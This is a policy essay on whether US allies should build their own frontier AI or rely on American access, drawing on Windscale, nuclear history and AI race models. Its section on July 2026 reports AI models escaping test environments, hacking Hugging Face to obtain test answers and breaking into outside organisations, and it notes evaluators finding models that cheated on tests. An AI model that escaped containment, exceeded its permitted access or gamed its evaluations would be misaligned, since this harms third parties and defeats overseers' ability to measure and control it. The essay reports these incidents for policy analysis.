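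In 1988 the British government estimated from radiation doses that the fire would eventually cause about 100 deaths from cancer. McNally and colleagues instead counted thyroid cancers among people born in the area between 1950 and 1958. In the two most contaminated zones they found five cases over forty years, compared with about seven expected at the rate in the rest of the county. With so few cases, the true risk could still have been 56% higher than elsewhere, but the study found little sign that the iodine did lasting harm.

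### Why Macmillan hid the report

The Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Windscale, wanted the government to publish Penney's report in full. Macmillan refused. He praised the report's "scrupulous honesty, even ruthlessness", but thought publishing it would badly shake public confidence in the nuclear programme. In IOP Publishing's *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents*, the radiation scientist Richard Wakeford gives the further reason that the failings it described could have endangered the talks on renewed cooperation with Washington.

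On 8 November 1957, the day of Britain's successful hydrogen bomb test, Macmillan told the Commons there was no evidence of significant harm to any person, animal or property (Hansard, 1957). The government published a shorter, less technical account that partly blamed errors of judgement by unnamed staff, and kept the full report secret until 1988.

Britain wanted a hydrogen bomb partly to win back American help, and it was hurrying to test one before a ban. So some of the pressure at Windscale came from Britain's wish to stop working alone. An AI supplier that rewarded allies for getting close to the frontier could likewise give them a reason to rush and to conceal accidents.

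The rush also lost Britain some of the output it was meant to secure. A November 1957 newspaper report in Papers Past claimed that the loss of fuel from Windscale had forced Britain to call off tests in the Pacific. Neither Windscale pile ran again. Tests resumed in 1958. Under the renewed partnership, Britain could send plutonium to the United States and receive tritium in return, which soon relieved the shortage and removed a reason to run a reactor dangerously.

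### Warheads and test sites

Britain's first high-yield bomb, Violet Club, entered service in 1958 with so much enriched uranium that a crash might have started a nuclear reaction. To prevent this, its designers filled the hollow core with thousands of steel balls, which ground crews had to drain out before the aircraft could use the bomb. The air force disliked the arrangement and received only a few of these weapons. Within a few years it had Red Snow, the British version of an American warhead, which did not need the steel balls.

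American designs weren't always safer, however. British specialists considered an explosive in some American warheads too easy to set off by accident, and used a less sensitive one of their own. But the British were more relaxed about unauthorised use. The United States began putting coded locks on its weapons in the early 1960s, while British crews armed the Royal Air Force's own bombs with a simple key until the last ones left service in 1998.

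Buying an ally's system can also mean accepting the risks in its design. In 1990 a panel of physicists advising Congress criticised the Trident D5 missile because its warheads sit around a rocket motor whose fuel could detonate in an accident. Britain had already chosen the missile and had no realistic way to redesign it.

France's nuclear tests are better evidence that building late and alone can be dangerous. On 1 May 1962 France set off a bomb code-named Béryl inside a mountain in the Algerian Sahara. The tunnel's seal failed, and a radioactive cloud escaped towards the spectators, who included two government ministers. Nine soldiers received doses of about 600 millisieverts, thirty times today's average annual limit for nuclear workers. France later moved its tests to Polynesia, where it exploded bombs in the atmosphere until 1974, eleven years after the United States, Britain and the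 Soviet Union agreed to stop. Fallout from one of the last tests reached Tahiti in July 1974.

France was still testing in the open air because it had started later and had turned down Kennedy's offer to help if it joined the ban. American assistance might have reduced the number of tests it needed.

The United States, the nuclear leader, also had serious accidents. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll exploded with two and a half times the predicted force, and its fallout injured Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. A plutonium fire broke out at the Rocky Flats weapons plant near Denver in September 1957, a month before the Windscale fire. In 1961 a bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which came close to detonating. The United States had many more weapons than Britain or France, so it would have had more accidents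 even with equal care. Governments on both sides of the Atlantic also kept many accidents secret, so these cases don't allow a fair comparison of accident rates.

### Does another competitor make everyone less careful?

A new programme can also affect safety by changing how others behave. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with *n* teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level *c* between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c − s* wins, so a weaker team can overtake a stronger one by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

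A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s·e* more to it than losing, so it gains ε·*s·e*/μ. The cost is an extra chance ε of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

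s = μ/(e·n)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams take every precaution. Each extra team lowers *s*, because a team that will probably lose anyway gives up less by being careless.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows its own skill, or everyone's. With enmity at 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Skill matters little (μ = 1): 2 teams | 3 teams | Skill matters a lot (μ = 6): 2 teams | 3 teams |
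|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own skill | 56% | 63% | 2% | 1% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 53% | 8% | 12% |

Adding a third team raises the danger in most of these cases, but lowers it when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill. In that situation, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams in the race.

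An allied laboratory would differ from the third team in the table. The model assumes that all teams draw their skill from the same range and mind losing to one another equally, but an ally would start well behind and mind an American victory much less than a Chinese one. When everyone's skill is public, the leader's safety equals its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. A European laboratory in third place behind American and Chinese developers would therefore not make the leader less careful unless it overtook the runner-up and narrowed the lead.

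The model also counts only disasters caused by the winner, but a developer in fifth place could release an AI system that helps someone attack a hospital. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for harm from the loser and finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of victory. In a summary of the paper, Emery-Xu adds that danger grows as the loser's effect on safety increases relative to the winner's, and that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless small leads are very decisive. This last result qualifies the earlier finding that openness is harmful.

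Adding teams may have another drawback if they draw on the same money and people. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which dividing a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed. A new European laboratory with its own public money would add to the pool, so this result applies less to it than to a laboratory that hired its staff from Anthropic or OpenAI.

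### Why safer technology can lead to more accidents

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows how a supplier's attempt to share only its safety methods, and not its models, could fail. The paper models two states that gain knowledge over time. At each step, a state can wait, use a cautious version of the technology, or use the most powerful version it can make. The powerful version is more likely to win the contest, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

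In one of the paper's examples, enmity is 0.3, one state is ahead, and the cautious version carries a 5% chance of disaster. If the powerful version carries a risk above about 20%, neither state uses it until one has fully mastered the technology. If the risk is below about 17%, both states use it whether they are leading, behind or level. Research that reduced the risk from 21% to 16% would lead them to accept a 16% chance of disaster in attempts where they would previously have waited or accepted 5%. A much bigger reduction would still be worthwhile, because the overall danger is low when the powerful version is very safe. The overall danger is also low when the powerful version is so dangerous that neither state will use it.

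Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. In AI, a company given a better filter against misuse might release a model it would otherwise have kept back. The filter would work as intended, but more people would have a dangerous model. A supplier that shares safety methods therefore needs to know what the recipient intends to do with them.

In the same model, latecomers are likely to cut corners on safety only if they are hostile to the leader and close enough to win by taking a risk. A state that is far behind has little to gain from the risk, and one on good terms with the leader has little reason to take it. Stafford and colleagues think Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to catch up with a new American weapon, whereas Russia might.

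Britain took risks at Windscale even though it did not regard an American lead as a disaster. It was trying to meet a deadline and qualify for American help. Measuring only enmity therefore misses other pressures that an allied programme may face, such as the desire for customers, prestige or better terms.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that falling behind creates some of the pressure to develop AI unsafely. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice immediately brought faster progress and more money, but increased the chooser's own risk, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind contributed to unsafe choices, as did attitudes to risk. Governments have advisers and more time to think than the participants did, but they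 have less reason to be careful because other people bear some of the harm from their mistakes.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that some newcomers don't take the danger seriously. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of the programmes were far from the frontier. An ally building a frontier programme would need a large public budget and would face more scrutiny.

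### Do allied developers have weaker rules?

A safety framework is a company's published account of which capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do if a model has them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one. They included the leading American developers as well as Mistral, Cohere and the Korean firms Naver and Samsung, but no Japanese company.

| Developer | Published framework | Main legal duties at home |
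|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Yes, revised several times | California requires large developers to publish a framework and report serious incidents |
| Mistral (France) | Signed the EU code of practice, which requires one for the riskiest models | EU law requires evaluation of models that pose systemic risk |
| Cohere (Canada) | Yes, from 2025, mainly about risks to business customers | No law specific to frontier models |
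| Naver (South Korea) | Yes, from 2024, with tests every three months | Risk management for models trained with at least 10^26 operations |
| Japanese developers | None among the Seoul signatories | A 2025 law without penalties |

The written promises differ less than the companies' sizes would suggest, but American developers have more people to carry them out and have tested far more capable models. Cohere's framework may suit a company that sells to offices, but it would be inadequate if a government asked Cohere to build a system that could break into power stations.

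Outside ratings can't show whether independent programmes are less safe, because they mostly leave out allied firms. The Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, graded five American and three Chinese companies in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI did best with a C+, while xAI and Meta got around a D, close to the Chinese companies. In October 2024 the French organisation SaferAI rated Mistral's risk management "very weak", but gave Meta and xAI the same label. SaferAI's ratings are two years old, but together with the institute's grades they suggest that the difference between a careful American company and a careless one is at least as large as any between America and its allies.

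Developers have few legal duties outside Europe. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer and found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Outside the European Union, none of the jurisdictions required developers to have their models evaluated. Almost all the public bodies that test models lack the power to act on what they find. A British or Canadian company that reached the frontier now could therefore face fewer binding duties at home than Anthropic does in California.

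Mistral faces stricter rules than California's. EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, so it can cover models that California's law does not. The same duties apply to American companies that sell in Europe, and they still apply if an ally builds its own model. Schwab and colleagues note that California's law also doesn't require companies to report near misses, and has no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report.

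Whether a developer publishes its models' weights probably matters more than any of these rules. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, partly because openness attracts customers who don't want to depend on a foreign supplier. Nobody can recall a published model or add safeguards to every copy, whereas Anthropic could put a new filter on Fable 5 within weeks of learning about a weakness. An ally that wants independence and influence has reason to publish weights, and doing so becomes riskier as its models approach the frontier.

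### The failures of July 2026

American developers have not shown that experience alone keeps a model under control. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of several models when they broke out of their test environment and reached the internet. They then hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find the test answers. Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into outside organisations from environments that should have been sealed.

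Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey describe these as cases that the companies themselves had made possible. OpenAI had turned safeguards off for the test and its containment failed, while Anthropic had set up its environments incorrectly. There had been a warning in June, when the independent evaluator METR reported that one of the same OpenAI models cheated too often for METR to measure its abilities reliably.

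Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body in an allied country, had trouble too. Schwab and colleagues report that it recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions by AI agents across ten of its evaluation runs. Good testers, public or private, can evidently misjudge what a new model will do.

If Mistral or Cohere had no similar incidents to report, that would be weak evidence of better practice, because less capable models are less able to break out and companies that run fewer tests find fewer failures. An ally that stays several months behind might still benefit, because American companies would encounter many of the dangers first. But it could prepare for them only if those companies published what went wrong, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in July. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that competition will encourage secrecy, and Macmillan's treatment of the Penney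 report shows that governments can be just as reluctant to disclose failures.

### "Access is not safety"

During training, developers make many of the decisions that determine how a model behaves, such as whether to reward honesty and how to avoid reinforcing bad habits. To Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, the events of July show that even an ally with secure access sees only the result of these decisions. Britain's institute described the behaviour of Mythos 5 in cyber testing as the clearest real-world sign it had seen of risks from autonomy and deception, and European governments had been asking for access to that model.

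Access gives a customer no vote on training, but an ally has other ways to influence it. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested American models before release and helped Anthropic test its safeguards by attacking them. The European Union can set conditions for selling in its large market, though people disagree about whether those conditions change the model itself. Schwab and colleagues cite one argument that a company can sell the same model everywhere and write more documentation for Europeans. They also cite the reply that the EU code's safety measures apply to the model, and that a separate European version would cost too much, so the code's rules become a worldwide minimum for companies that sign it.

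These forms of influence are fragile. Britain temporarily lost early access to new models in September 2026, and Schwab and colleagues report Anton Leicht's view that the EU's enforcement against frontier developers is politically weak. But building its own model would not give an ally a say over American models either. Sweden could help build a trustworthy system and still be harmed if an American one escaped from a test and attacked Swedish computers. Sweden might even lose influence if American companies stopped showing unreleased models to testers whose government was financing a competitor.

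An ally that built its own model would have engineers who understood training from experience and could tell regulators which American assurances to believe. Its hospitals and ministries could also refuse a foreign model that looked unsafe, because they would have an alternative.

### Would a publicly owned project be safer?

Abecassis and colleagues argue that a multinational project could be more responsible than private laboratories because it would not have to pursue short-term profit or market share. They expect its commitment to safety to attract researchers who dislike the secrecy of the big companies, and think competition for those researchers might push other developers to behave better. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey are more cautious. They say a partnership would be free to choose strategies that commercial competition discourages, but would not favour safety by default.

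Merging national efforts should reduce the risk in any case. Suppose, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, that nobody knows anyone's skill, μ is 1 and enmity is 0.5. With three teams, one American, one Chinese and one joint allied, the chance of disaster is 33%. If seven allies each entered separately, making nine teams, it would be 78%. Seven equally skilled allied laboratories are implausible, but the comparison supports pooling by any group of governments that has already decided to build.

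Windscale is a reason not to rely on public ownership for safety. It had no shareholders, but it was under pressure from ministers who wanted a bomb before a test ban and who also decided what the public would learn about the fire. A joint AI project could face similar pressure from governments that had spent tens of billions and promised voters a model by a certain date. Several governments might find it harder to agree on a cover-up than one did, but they would all have an interest in protecting the project's reputation.

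Britain also had few independent experts. Penney investigated a plant whose plutonium went into his own bombs. When an MP asked for an independent committee, Macmillan replied that all the real experts worked for the Atomic Energy Authority in some way. The government later set up a nuclear inspectorate, and one of its first recruits, in 1960, was Ronald Gausden, who had managed the piles on the day of the fire. A joint AI laboratory would have the same problem if it hired most of Europe's experienced model builders. Its members would have to keep some of them outside the laboratory, in a body such as Britain's AI Security Institute, and give that body the power to delay a release, a power almost no public evaluator has today.

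## What terms of access would make an ally less likely to build?

When Washington lifted its controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access whenever it saw fit, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Several writers have proposed firmer terms. To discourage an ally from building its own model, the terms would have to make a cutoff less likely and convince the ally of this. The supplier will also care whether the terms spread dangerous know-how and whether the ally takes on safety duties in return. These aims conflict because the terms an ally would find most convincing, such as a copy of the model on its own computers, are the riskiest for the supplier.

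### Why a promise is harder to believe than a machine

Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) compares hosted AI with fighter aircraft. A fighter is largely fixed once the buyer has it, but the developer and Washington can keep changing what a hosted model does and who may use it.

A promise about a hosted model is hard to check. An air force can test the aircraft it bought by flying it, but a ministry with hosted access can't easily tell whether the developer has slowed the model down or begun sending some requests to a weaker one. A supplier could therefore keep its promise of access in name while providing much less than the ally expected.

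The promise is also easy to break, since Washington only has to write to one company, and future governments will have to keep it too. In the invented example from the theory, an ally that depends on hosted access starts to build when it puts the chance of a cutoff above 56%. A risk of 8% a year over a ten-year plan is enough to exceed that. Suppose the ally expects a 3% risk in each of the next four years and 12% in each of the six years after that. The total risk is about 59%, so the ally builds even though it trusts the present administration.

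Taking delivery of the machines doesn't completely remove an ally's fear of being cut off. CSIS's *The Transatlantic Tech Clash* describes how rumours of a "kill switch" in the American F-35 fighter spread in Europe after Washington cut off weapons and intelligence to Ukraine. Even without a switch, an F-35 needs American parts and software updates, though it would decline over months without them, whereas a hosted model would stop working the day access was withdrawn.

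The main proposals deal with this problem in different ways.

| Terms | Who would have to agree | What the United States would risk | How a later government could break them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rules on access | The administration, the developers and each ally | Slower action in a crisis, and misuse by users whom an ally vetted badly | Rewrite the rules, or call any dispute an emergency |
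| A guarantee of access | The president, and Congress if the guarantee is to be law | Loss of leverage over the ally | Withdraw it, or supply a weaker model |
| Weights on allied soil | The developer, Washington and a secure operator in the ally's territory | Theft, and misuse that it cannot stop remotely | Refuse the next model |
| Mutual dependence | Developers and host governments | Losing supplies or computing power in a dispute | Build substitutes at home, then cut access |
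| Access in return for controls | The administration and the ally's parliament | Misuse, and programmes that allies start in order to trade them away | Withdraw access after the ally has changed its laws |
| A US-led partnership | Congress, the companies and several parliaments | Spies, and engineers who take their skills home | Lock the allies out |

### Publishing the rules

Chicago Policy Review recommends that Washington agree a framework with its allies before improvised decisions create a hierarchy that none of them helped design. The framework would set out what determines the level of capability each ally gets, when Washington may restrict access, and what protects allies from a sudden withdrawal. In return, allies with better access would adopt common cybersecurity standards, report incidents, check who uses the models and limit onward transfer. *Allies and partners* (Scott and Pan,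 2026), an Atlantic Council brief published eleven days before the June cutoff, similarly recommends contingency plans to keep allies' services running through political crises, and a system for sharing information about AI risks in real time.

The Chicago article doesn't say how much notice an ally should get before a cutoff. But notice may be the most useful part of such a framework, because it reduces both the damage from a cutoff and the fear of one. A hospital with six months' warning can move to another model. If notice cut the ally's loss in the invented example from 3,000 to 2,400, the ally would not build unless it thought a cutoff was at least 69% likely.

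No government would accept six months' delay in an emergency, though, and American officials thought they had one in June. The framework would need an exception for emergencies. A later administration could abuse it, but less easily if it were narrow and expired after a few days. The USSC suggests having independent experts assess alleged jailbreaks, so that officials block only what the evidence supports. In June, British and Australian testers could have repeated Amazon's work on Fable 5 while Anthropic suspended the functions involved. American officials could still have ignored the result, but they would have had to explain why.

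A framework like this would spread almost no know-how and would bring substantial safety duties. Its weakness is credibility, because an administration can rewrite the rules it publishes. The US government has so far published no such rules. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes uncertainty even among American companies about the "trusted partner" programme. Dean Ball, a former adviser on Trump's AI strategy whom the USSC quotes, expects American licensing to remain informal, "with no consistent rules".

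### Guaranteeing access

Reiners wants Washington to guarantee Europeans access to American AI. How much this would reassure them depends on who gives the guarantee. A later president may not keep an earlier one's promise, and Congress overrode two presidents' nuclear promises to Britain in 1946. An act of Congress that stopped the Commerce Department from cutting off named allies would last longer, because a later president could not repeal it alone. But Congress would almost certainly include an exception for national security, which was the reason Howard Lutnick gave for the June directive.

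Companies can make promises too. According to RUSI, Microsoft tried to reassure Brussels by pledging to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its European services. A lawsuit might shorten a cutoff, but a company usually has to obey an export control while challenging it. The legal publication Lawfare concludes that contracts and corporate structure can reduce Europe's exposure, but that no guarantee can put American-owned AI beyond the American government's reach.

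Washington's recent agreements with its allies contain little that would bind it. CEPA, a Washington think tank, examined a framework under which the EU was to buy $40 billion of American AI chips, and found neither a binding way to pay for them nor a guarantee of supply. Before the June cutoff, Jacob Helberg announced "we say no to weaponised dependency" at a signing of the Pax Silica declaration, according to Central Chronicle's *US says ‘Pax Silica’ declaration rejects weaponised dependency*. On 15 November the United States and nine partners signed a broader declaration in San Francisco. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that it proposes five working groups, including one on the use of advanced AI, and leaves open how governments will carry out their commitments.

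A guarantee of access would be easier to believe if breaking it cost Washington money. Washington could, for example, deposit funds with a neutral body, which would pay the ally for each day of a cutoff. The payments would discourage cutoffs and partly compensate the ally if one happened. American officials would probably object to paying a fine for using a power they consider essential, but the ally could judge from that objection how much to trust a guarantee without a penalty.

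### Weights on allied soil

In May 2025 an OpenAI representative and armed guards brought locked metal briefcases to Los Alamos containing the weights of o3, then the company's leading reasoning model. *The classified frontier* (2026) explains that someone had to carry the weights in because the laboratory's supercomputer was on a classified network with no outside connection. OpenAI could deliver a model to a Japanese ministry in the same way, and Washington could not then switch it off.

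The ally could rely on that model, but not on getting the next one. A cyber defence agency would ask for a replacement within months, and a hostile administration could withhold it by doing nothing.

Theft of the model's weights is the main danger to the supplier. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, cites a scale of five security levels in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. In 2024, when Belfield was writing, no AI company had reached the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff. Stopping a determined state takes the fourth or fifth. An allied operator would therefore need better security than the American developers had then. Belfield compares the weights to reactor fuel shipped from a central plant to power stations, because inspectors would have to check that the operator did not copy the model or retrain it to do something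 dangerous. Engineers who adapted the model would also learn something about how it was made, though less than from training one.

If both governments had to approve each use of the model, as with NATO's dual-key weapons, neither could misuse it alone. But the United States could then block the ally's use, which would bring back the risk of a cutoff. An ally that fears abandonment would prefer an encrypted copy of the model. The copy would stay locked while hosted access continued, and a neutral body would release the key if Washington cut access without the agreed notice. The United States would then lose control of the model only if it broke its own promise. It would still have to trust the neutral body and replace the copy with each new generation of the model. If it stopped replacing the copy, the ally would at least have early warning of a possible cutoff.

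### Making the supplier need the ally

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argues that middle powers should import frontier AI. He told the charity 80,000 Hours that they should offer "compute-for-access" to secure it. An ally would build data centres that American developers need to serve their customers, and in return ask for guaranteed access on terms at least as good as those in the American commercial market. The developers would lose computing power if relations broke down, so they would have a reason to lobby Washington against a cutoff. Running the data centres would teach the ally little about training models.

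A promise to treat an ally like American customers protects it less than it seems to. On 12 June Anthropic turned off both models for Americans as well as foreigners, so an ally with that promise would still have lost access. The promise also wouldn't cover a model the public can't buy, such as Mythos 5.1, which went only to approved American organisations.

Allies could also combine their positions in the supply chain. guywj's *The Future's Not Set* discusses a plan that Judith Dada outlined in the *Economist* after the cutoff. The Netherlands would contribute ASML's chip-making machines, South Korea memory chips, Canada and Norway energy, and Britain talent and security expertise. Each country's position is fragile, but together the countries might be strong enough to bargain for access.

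This kind of leverage can weaken over time. Chicago Policy Review points out that the more indispensable a foreign supplier becomes, the more pressure the US government faces to develop a domestic alternative. A threat to withhold Dutch machines would strengthen the case in Congress for funding an American substitute, though developing one could take many years. Data centres are much easier to replace, so Leicht's bargain would be most credible while developers are short of computing power. An ally might therefore want a long contract before the shortage ends. Mutual dependence also creates no safety obligations unless the two sides write them into the deal.

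### Trading access for controls

Washington could instead let allies use its best unreleased models, under monitoring, if they helped to stop dangerous systems from spreading. An ally might secure its laboratories, check who rents its chips, or forbid companies to publish the weights of models that would help attackers. The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe has made a similar proposal, called "Chips for Peace", in which a coalition, probably led by the United States, would regulate AI for safety and share the benefits to make up for the burden of regulation.

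This bargain would impose stricter safety duties than any of the other proposals, except perhaps a joint project. For allies it trusted less, the supplier could also offer an older model, limit its speed or filter its answers. But monitoring is a drawback for the ally. Lawfare distinguishes the American power to cut off a service from what it calls the "long arm", the power to make an American company hand over data stored abroad. A defence ministry that worried about the long arm would want its own model for secret work, even if the American one was reliable.

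Allies also dislike changing their laws at another government's request. In July, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the EU's legislation was "not up for negotiation", even as the Commission sought access to Mythos. On 12 November, *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (Euronews, 2026) reported that EU countries objected to the expansion of Pax Silica partly because it might limit their freedom to regulate. The EU was not among the ten signatories three days later.

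Another difficulty is who acts first. A parliament may need years to pass a law and years more to repeal it, while the US government can end access within hours. An ally that acted first could give up its freedom to build and then lose its access. Both governments would risk less by moving in small steps, such as exchanging a year of better access for a year of stricter security at the ally's laboratories.

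### A partnership led by the United States

Belfield's own proposal is much larger. The American government, its allies and the leading companies would pay for a computing cluster and train frontier models on it together. Belfield's example is the F-35 programme, which has three tiers of foreign partners based on how much they pay. A partner's tier affects how much technology it receives, which contracts it can bid for and how soon it gets aircraft.

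The project would start with a pilot and grow if it worked. Later it would absorb other private and national projects, and chip makers might eventually sell their best chips only to the partnership. This would do more than any other proposal to stop allies from building separately, because members would have merged their own programmes into the project and could not easily buy the chips to start again.

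Belfield expects the American government to make the decisions. Allies would be consulted, and could leave if they disagreed. Their threat to leave would be much weaker once they had paid, because the computers would be in the United States, guarded by American security agencies. A later administration could also lock allied staff out, as the United States did to Britain after the Second World War. If that happened, the staff would take their skills home, and governments that had spent tens of billions on a shared model would be under pressure to build another.

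For a separate agreement on chip sales, Belfield also suggests chips that would start a large training run only after every party had approved it cryptographically. In a joint project, these chips would give each member a veto over new models, including on safety grounds. Washington would worry about gridlock, and the veto would not guarantee any member the use of a finished model.

Belfield ranks the partnership above projects run by companies or by one government for safety, legitimacy and resistance to misuse, but second for security and last for feasibility. These rankings are judgements, and those for safety and legitimacy depend on allies having some influence, which American control would limit.

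### Choosing who gets in

All of these arrangements exclude some countries. According to Chicago Policy Review, Japan, Britain, Australia and a "narrower set of European states" will probably negotiate for the best models, while others may get weaker ones and shorter notice. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes a similar division in American chip policy between allies, which belong to the supply chain, and clients, which may only buy from it.

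Giving one ally access to a model can hurt another ally that doesn't get it. If Germany gets a model that Poland doesn't, Polish firms have to compete against German ones that use it, and attackers may turn to Polish networks because they are easier to break into. The two countries also share a single market, so a company with offices in both would have to keep some of its staff away from the model. Poland would then have good reason to push for a European alternative. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere told Axios that governments were deciding to work with the American system where they could and "build around what we can't".

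Rules about which allies get access can also encourage building. Congress's 1958 test of "substantial progress" rewarded allies for having a nuclear weapons programme, and the F-35 programme's tiers reward the partners with the most to contribute. Paying allies not to build has a similar effect, because a government with a half-finished model can demand a higher payment than one that never started.

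Rules based on conduct would avoid most of this. A small ally can secure its computers, report incidents and vet its users without having a frontier laboratory, and the supplier wants it to do those things anyway. Washington would have to give up some discretion, because it could not easily refuse a government that had passed every test, even one it disliked. It would also have to let others help write the tests if it wanted them to accept the results. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should be part of the process so that controls were not "something that gets imposed".

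American developers could avoid choosing who gets access by publishing their models' weights for everyone. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, an earlier American government assessment, said that open weights could strengthen cooperation with allies, but that rivals could use the same models for their armed forces and intelligence services.

### The case for withholding

Concern about rivals is also the main reason to refuse allies access. China could learn from a frontier model released worldwide, for instance by training its own models on the answers, and each foreign customer gives it another way to get those answers. Another CEPA article partly attributes the June restrictions to American disappointment with chip controls, because China had found other ways to get computing power and allies had resisted tightening the rules. If officials cannot contain the chips, they may see controlling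 the models as the next best option.

The supplier can also argue that refusing access from the start is safer than letting allies grow dependent, especially if it doubts that its future governments will be steady. That argument is strongest for a new kind of model that no ally has used. It's much weaker for the models that British hospitals and German manufacturers already rely on, because withholding those would be a cutoff. Refusing an ally only the newest generation falls between these cases, because the ally would keep its old models but fall behind American users.

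Another reply, from the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, is that Chinese models can reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does. American controls cannot restrict those models, so they mainly change whom the ally buys from. This would not apply to a model far ahead of any Chinese one, such as those that American companies are reportedly holding back. For such a model, a delay of some weeks while defenders repaired their systems would be reasonable, provided that allied defenders were included. Banning people by nationality is harder to justify, because a spy can use an American's account and a vetted British power company is unlikely to misuse the model.

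Withholding access could also damage the American lead it is supposed to protect. Chicago Policy Review argues that worldwide sales pay for the next generation of models, so it recommends restricting only the most advanced systems. Restrictions also give European politicians a reason to close their market. After the June directive, Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament who used to work for Meta, called for Europe to reserve its data and market mainly for European technology and to "build our own frontier AI".

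Allies might accept more restrictions if they saw the dangers of AI for themselves. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* says that debates about sovereignty have so far focused on dependence, and that after the Fable cutoff most governments worried about the kill switch rather than what the model could do. It suggests this could change if widely available models caused serious harm across borders, for example by disabling power grids. Governments that had been through such an attack would probably agree more readily to safety duties and brief emergency suspensions, as long as the rules also bound the United States.
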